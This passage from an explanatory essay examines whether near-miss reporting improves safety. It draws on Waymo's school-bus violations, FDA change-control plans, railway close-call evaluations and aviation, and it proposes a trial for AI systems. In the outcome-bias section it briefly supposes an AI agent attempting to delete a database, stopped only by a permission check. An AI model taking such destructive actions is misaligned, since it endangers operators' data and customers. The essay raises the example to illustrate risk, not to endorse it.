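The comparison is also less exact than the arithmetic makes it look. If Waymo was running more cars in December, the same number of violations would mean a lower rate. If the district was examining its videos more closely after October, it would have found a larger share of the later violations. Companies also tend to act after an unusually bad period, when the count will often fall whether or not the fix works. It helps to count something more common than violations, such as each time a car starts to move before the stop arm retracts, even if it then stops.

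#### The investigations in November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether a recall had solved the problem. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. It is also trying to find out what caused them.

This confirms that the violations continued, but not that they became more frequent, because the period after the fix was much longer. If there were 40 incidents in the three months before the fix and 60 in the ten school months after it, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than half. The real numbers are not public. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the agency's filing, notes that NHTSA has marked the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential.

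Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That would be strong evidence that the improvements worked if districts are still checking their cameras as carefully as before. At the rate seen in Austin just after the November update, about 16 violations would have been expected in the 20 or so school weeks since March, so having none by chance would be very unlikely. Any improvement probably came from changes made after the November update, since violations continued for at least two months after it. However, events can occur without a citation, as happened with the first event that Waymo linked to the fault.

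A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand another recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months. It has not yet determined a probable cause.

### When a correction needs a regulator's approval

NHTSA does not approve automated driving software before companies release it, so Waymo could correct its cars within weeks. It filed the recall on 10 December, 23 days after finishing the update. The drawback is that the company judges its own correction before the regulator checks it.

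US medical devices follow stricter rules. A manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If every retraining required one, hospitals might use a model with a known fault for months. Since December 2022, US law has therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes in advance. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance for AI devices asks for three parts:

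- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, including the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the methods control those risks.

Suppose a program detects bleeding on adults' brain scans. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it every six months on new scans, including cases it missed in hospitals. Each new version would have to detect at least as many bleeds as the last, for every type of scanner and every age group, without raising more false alarms. If a version failed, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. The manufacturer also could not use the plan to extend the program to children, because that would change its intended use.

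Such a plan works well for expected problems, like a new type of scanner. If a near-miss report reveals an unexpected problem and the correction falls outside the plan, the manufacturer has to go back to the ordinary rules. A plan can also preserve a mistake in the original tests. If Epic's first sepsis model had had a plan that tested each update against the same billing codes, updates could have passed even though the model still missed the patients whom doctors had overlooked.

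## Does near-miss reporting reduce accidents?

NHTSA can check whether Waymo's cars still pass stopped school buses, which is a single kind of failure. It is much harder to find out whether a whole reporting programme reduces accidents, because accidents are rare and companies also buy equipment, retrain staff and replace managers while the programme runs. US railways have made one of the most thorough attempts to measure the effect.

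### A close-call programme on the railways

In 2002, researchers at the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates US railway safety, observed that accidents caused by human error had not fallen much for a decade. The FRA's database recorded what had happened but not why. Workers also had good reasons to keep quiet. Managers traditionally disciplined people who broke safety rules, and under a 1908 law injured workers could get compensation only by proving that the railway was negligent, so each side gained by blaming the other.

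The FRA responded with the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), modelled partly on aviation's ASRS. A worker reports an unsafe event to an outside body, now NASA, which removes identifying details. A review team of union, management and FRA representatives then looks for causes and recommends how the railway could correct them. The railway agrees not to discipline workers for events they report, with exceptions such as events that injured someone or involved a wilful violation.

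*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed the programme for five years at each of four pilot sites, two freight railways and two passenger railways. The evaluators interviewed staff, surveyed attitudes to safety and compared derailments before and after the programme began.

| Site | Measure | Change | Comparison | Main weakness |
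|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derailments caused by human error, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 to 2.87 (−41%) | Another site on the same railway: 2.15 to 2.35 (+9%, not significant) | The pilot site began with more than twice the comparison site's rate |
| 2 | Derailments caused by damaged switches, per month | 0.80 to 0.56 (−30%) | Months before the programme, plus months when workers used it little | Evaluators decided afterwards which months counted as low use |
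| 3 | Yard derailments, per month | 3.2 to 2.6 (−20%, not significant) | None | Another safety programme ran at the same time |
| 4 | All derailments, per year | 22 to 15 (−32%) | Parts of the same railway without the programme: 391 to 234 (−40%) | No figures for the amount of traffic |

#### The strongest result

Site 1 provides the best evidence that the programme worked. Its review team received many reports about derailments, so the railway added a yard camera and reflective markers that made switch positions easier to see. Derailments then fell sharply, while the comparison site, which reported to the same senior manager, had no significant change.

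However, a site with an unusually high derailment rate often improves without help, and even after improving, Site 1 had more derailments per car moved than the comparison site. The evaluators also chose derailments as their measure partly because staff had told them that derailments were falling, which made a favourable result more likely than if they had chosen the measure in advance. Figures for derailments with other causes could have shown whether the track or the trains were improving too, but the railway's managers did not provide them.

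The site also reported a 53% fall in the cost of incidents caused by human error. The fall was not statistically significant, and the figure excludes a month in which one derailment caused more than $2 million of damage.

#### Low-use months

The explanation of how reporting could prevent derailments at Site 2 is convincing. A train can damage a switch by passing through it when it is set for the other track. Crews used to try to repair the damage themselves to avoid discipline, and a bad repair could derail the next train. Once crews could report the damage without punishment, managers had the switch repaired properly.

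The statistics are weaker because the evaluators counted a month as "high use" if workers reported at least one damaged switch to C3RS, and grouped the programme's other months with the years before it began. This is like a drug trial that moves patients who stop taking their pills into the untreated group. This comparison may show the programme's effect when people use it, but a railway deciding whether to join needs to know the average effect, including the months when people lose interest.

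The rates in the table amount to about 43 derailments in the low-use months and 25 in the high-use months, a gap that chance could plausibly produce. The evaluators' result is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but it depends on their adjustment for heavier snow during the programme. They assumed that derailments rise roughly in proportion to snowfall, although trains can damage switches in summer too.

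Injuries at Site 2 averaged 7.60 a month in periods of high use, 18% fewer than the 9.29 a month in periods of low use. Low use again included the years before the programme, plus more than a year when the review team produced few relevant corrections after losing many members at once. The evaluators asked team members which corrections could have affected injuries, so the people who ran the programme helped define the periods used to judge it.

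#### Why a comparison group matters

Derailments at Site 4 fell by almost a third, but they fell even more on the parts of the railway without the programme. Derailments caused by human error fell by similar amounts, 41% at the pilot site and 39% elsewhere, so neither comparison shows that the programme made the difference. Site 3 had no comparison group, so its 20% fall could easily have happened without C3RS.

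Site 4 also had more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site. Ranney and colleagues found that many of these reports contained little detail, apparently because some workers mainly wanted protection from discipline. Workers distrusted management, unions did not help carry out corrections, and the railway made fewer corrections. Ranking the programmes by reports per worker would therefore have put the least effective one first.

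Discipline hearings at Site 3 fell by 39%, from 3.3 to 2.0 a month. Ranney and colleagues estimate that this avoided 89 hearings and saved about $890,000. The fall is poor evidence of safer work, because the programme protects people who report rule violations from discipline, though it may still benefit the railway and its staff. The evaluators rejected a similar measure at Site 1, the number of drivers who lost their certification, because immunity alone could have reduced it.

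Together, the pilots give reasonable evidence that C3RS can reduce derailments where detailed reports lead to physical corrections, but not a reliable estimate of the average effect. The evaluators got no usable result even for the most common type of report, about trains going too fast, because they found no independent measure of speeding.

### Results from the wider programme

Evidence from later years is less clear. CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment* cites a 2024 FRA analysis in which accidents and incidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at participating railways and 3% at others. This comparison cannot establish that the programme caused the larger fall, although the article says studies show that it "reduced" accidents by about 20%. Railways chose whether to join, and managers who volunteer for a reporting programme may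 also spend more on training or maintenance. Many participants carry passengers, so their work and equipment differ from those of the large freight railways outside the programme.

*Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) found lower accident rates at participating railways in some of the FRA's accident data, but not consistently over time, and could not separate the programme's effect from that of other safety measures.

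They also classified 232 corrections that railways had made in response to reports. About 44% were administrative, such as a revised procedure, and 27% were symbolic, such as a new sign. Only 16% were engineering changes. A sign works only if people notice and obey it, so it may have less effect than a redesigned switch. Only one railway in the study formally tracked its corrections and their results, so most of the others had no good way to tell which corrections worked.

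Corrections can also be slow. NASA normally holds a report for at least 30 days to protect the person who sent it, and processing can take up to 90 days. It now has a faster process for urgent hazards, but even that can take five days.

#### Few railways have joined

According to GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), 23 of nearly 800 US railways were taking part in the close call reporting programme in August 2022, and railways outside it employed about 77% of eligible workers. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* had 21 entries on 24 August 2026, including a pilot at Norfolk Southern, one of the large freight companies. The two sources may count railways differently, but participation has remained low.

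The six largest freight railways promised to join the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) in 2023, after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. About two and a half years after the derailment, none had fully joined. They argued that C3RS was slow, less effective than their own programmes and open to abuse by workers who repeatedly broke rules. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026) made it a regulation that workers who report are protected against losing certification. Railways no longer need to apply for waivers to offer this protection, but participation is still voluntary.

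Because participation was low, the pilot results may not apply to every railway. Even the successful Site 1 left the programme after the parties failed to agree on how to run it in future. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a recent trial at three terminals of a large freight railway. Workers there doubted that their reports would stay confidential, and many reports lacked detail. The railway had originally planned to run the trial for only 12 months and had ended earlier safety initiatives after a year, which may have added to the distrust.

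Lessons also failed to spread between the three terminals. One review team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and changed the terminology locally. The team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem but did not recommend a wider correction. The evaluators studied how the trial worked, not whether accidents fell, so the trial provides no further evidence about derailments.

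### Industrial sites and hospitals

*The importance of near miss reporting to further improve safety performance* (Jones, Kirchsteiger and Bjerke, 1999) describes an encouraging trend at sites of the Norwegian industrial company Norsk Hydro. Lost-time injuries (those that keep someone away from work) fell as workers reported more near misses.

If reporting prevents injuries, we would expect injuries to fall as near-miss reports rise, but other causes could produce the same pattern. Suppose a new manager asks workers to report near misses and, in the same year, puts guards on dangerous machines. Reports would rise and injuries would fall even if nobody read the reports. A company can also lower its count of lost-time injuries by giving injured workers light duties instead of sending them home. To rule out such explanations, researchers would need to compare sites that introduced reporting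 with similar sites that made only the other changes.

*How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies of reporting in hospitals. It found some evidence that hospitals changed procedures or working conditions after reports, but little evidence that patient outcomes improved. This does not show that reporting has no effect, because many hospitals may collect reports without acting on them, as federal inspectors found in the United States.

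Hospital studies also need to measure harm separately from the reports, because a campaign for more reporting raises the number of incidents reported. Researchers can review random samples of patient records from before and after the campaign, using the same definition of harm for both.

### When a good outcome looks like proof of safety

A near miss can make people less careful if they judge their decision by its result, a mistake called outcome bias. Suppose an action has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident each time. Someone who does it ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing no accident. If they initially thought the action was equally likely to be this dangerous or completely safe, ten good outcomes should lower their estimate of the probability that it is dangerous only from 50% to about 47%. But they can feel like proof that the action is safe, much as thousands of harmless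 encounters made the helicopter route near Washington seem acceptable.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007 to test whether an airline's safety improved after different kinds of event. The statistical model compared each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between airlines could not explain the results. Safety improved after an airline's own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear sign of danger.

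The study has no comparison group of airlines without reporting systems, so it cannot measure the effect of those systems. An airline that has just had an unusually bad year may also improve by chance. But the difference between obvious and less obvious near misses matters for learned components, whose failures often look normal. If an agent tries to delete a database and only the last barrier, a permission check, stops it, the operator can easily conclude that the system is safe because the check worked.

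Reviewers can reduce this bias by judging the decision before they learn how the event ended. They can also record the harm that the last barrier prevented alongside the actual outcome. The report on the agent would then include how many customer records were at risk, as well as the fact that none were lost.

### Did reporting make flying safe?

CBS News repeats the common claim that aviation's reporting programme, which began in 1976, helped make flying the safest form of travel in the United States. The timing fits, because passengers' risk of death fell steeply from the 1970s onwards.

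But other safety measures were introduced in the same period. The TWA crash that led to the ASRS also led the FAA to require airliners to carry equipment that warns crews when they are too close to the ground. Both measures could have prevented another crash of the same kind, so a later fall in such crashes does not show how much either contributed. Engines also became more reliable, simulators allowed crews to practise emergencies, and air traffic controllers got better radar. From the early 1990s, large US airliners had to carry TCAS, a system that warns crews of possible collisions with other aircraft.

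Comparing countries would not easily show whether reporting reduces accidents, because countries with good reporting systems often also have newer aircraft, stronger regulators and better-paid controllers. We also can't simply divide the credit between reporting and technology. Engineers may learn from reports which warnings pilots misunderstand, then build a better warning system that prevents an accident. Without the reports, that improvement might have come later or not at all.

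Reporting has very likely prevented some aviation accidents. A warning about the earlier near miss at the same spot might have prevented the TWA crash, and NASA alerts removed hazards by prompting corrected charts and clearer airport markings. But nobody has shown what share of the long-term improvement in aviation safety is due to reporting.

A narrower study of hazards that NASA reported to airports could give a better answer. Researchers could use flight data, instead of voluntary reports, to compare how often crews made the same error before and after each correction. Airports still waiting for a similar correction could be the comparison group. This would measure the effect on particular errors, but not on fatal crashes, which are very rare.

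### A trial for AI systems

No published study appears to have measured whether near-miss reporting reduces accidents involving AI. The *AIR* experiment comes closest, but it tested software that writes protective rules for agents, not a programme in which people report events from real use.

Researchers could run a stepped-wedge trial, in which sites start near-miss reporting at different times. For example, they could randomly divide 12 hospitals that use the same sepsis-warning model into four groups of three, with a new group starting every three months.

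| Group | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | Months 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Usual practice | Reporting | Reporting | Reporting | Reporting |
| B | Usual practice | Usual practice | Reporting | Reporting | Reporting |
| C | Usual practice | Usual practice | Usual practice | Reporting | Reporting |
| D | Usual practice | Usual practice | Usual practice | Usual practice | Reporting |

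Every hospital eventually gets the programme, which makes hospitals easier to recruit. In most periods, some hospitals have reporting and others do not. If the developer updates the model in month 8, all 12 hospitals receive the update together, so the researchers can separate its effect from that of reporting, which they could not do in a simple before-and-after study.

To measure the programme's success, auditors would check a random sample of patients every month, including those the model did not flag, for dangerous errors that affected care, such as a missed infection that delayed treatment. The number of reports would be a poor measure because the programme is meant to increase it. The auditors should not know which hospitals had started reporting, and they should use the same definition of a dangerous error and check the same number of patients throughout.

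The researchers should choose the main measure before the trial starts and count every month after a hospital joins, even if its staff stop sending reports. These two rules would avoid the main problems at the first two railway sites. They should also record how many reports led to corrections. If errors do not fall, this record would help show whether the corrections failed or the hospitals never made any.

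The trial needs a large sample. Suppose dangerous errors affect 20 in every 1,000 audited patients and the programme reduces this to 14. A simple comparison of two equal groups would need about 14,500 patients in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the error rate fell from 1 in 1,000 to 0.7 in 1,000, the same comparison would need about 300,000. A stepped trial would probably need more, because patients at the same hospital tend to resemble one another and the analysis must allow for changes over time. The design therefore suits fairly common errors and near misses but would be impractical for deaths.

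#### When one report improves every copy

When hospitals share a model, the effect of reporting is harder to measure, a problem the railway pilots did not have. If a nurse in group A reports a fault and the developer corrects the model, errors immediately fall in groups B, C and D as well. The trial then finds little difference between hospitals with and without reporting, even though reporting reduced errors in both.

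The researchers could limit the hospital trial to local corrections, such as clearer screens, better staff training or a second check before treatment. To test how reports affect developers, they would need to compare different products. For example, they could randomly choose which of 20 companies get a reporting programme first, then audit each company's model in the same way. Twenty companies is a small sample, though, and their models may differ greatly in quality.

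A study could also compare kinds of fault within one product. Auditors might find 40 minor faults, send a random half to the developer at once and the rest three months later, and measure how often each fault recurs during those three months. That would test whether the developer effectively corrects faults it is told about, but not whether nurses would have found and reported them.

The developer should immediately receive any report of a fault that could seriously injure someone and correct every copy as soon as possible, even though this removes the comparison group. Researchers can still measure how long each of these faults was present before the developer learned of it. Stored inputs and outputs would show when the fault first appeared, and the researchers could then compare the delays before and after the programme began.
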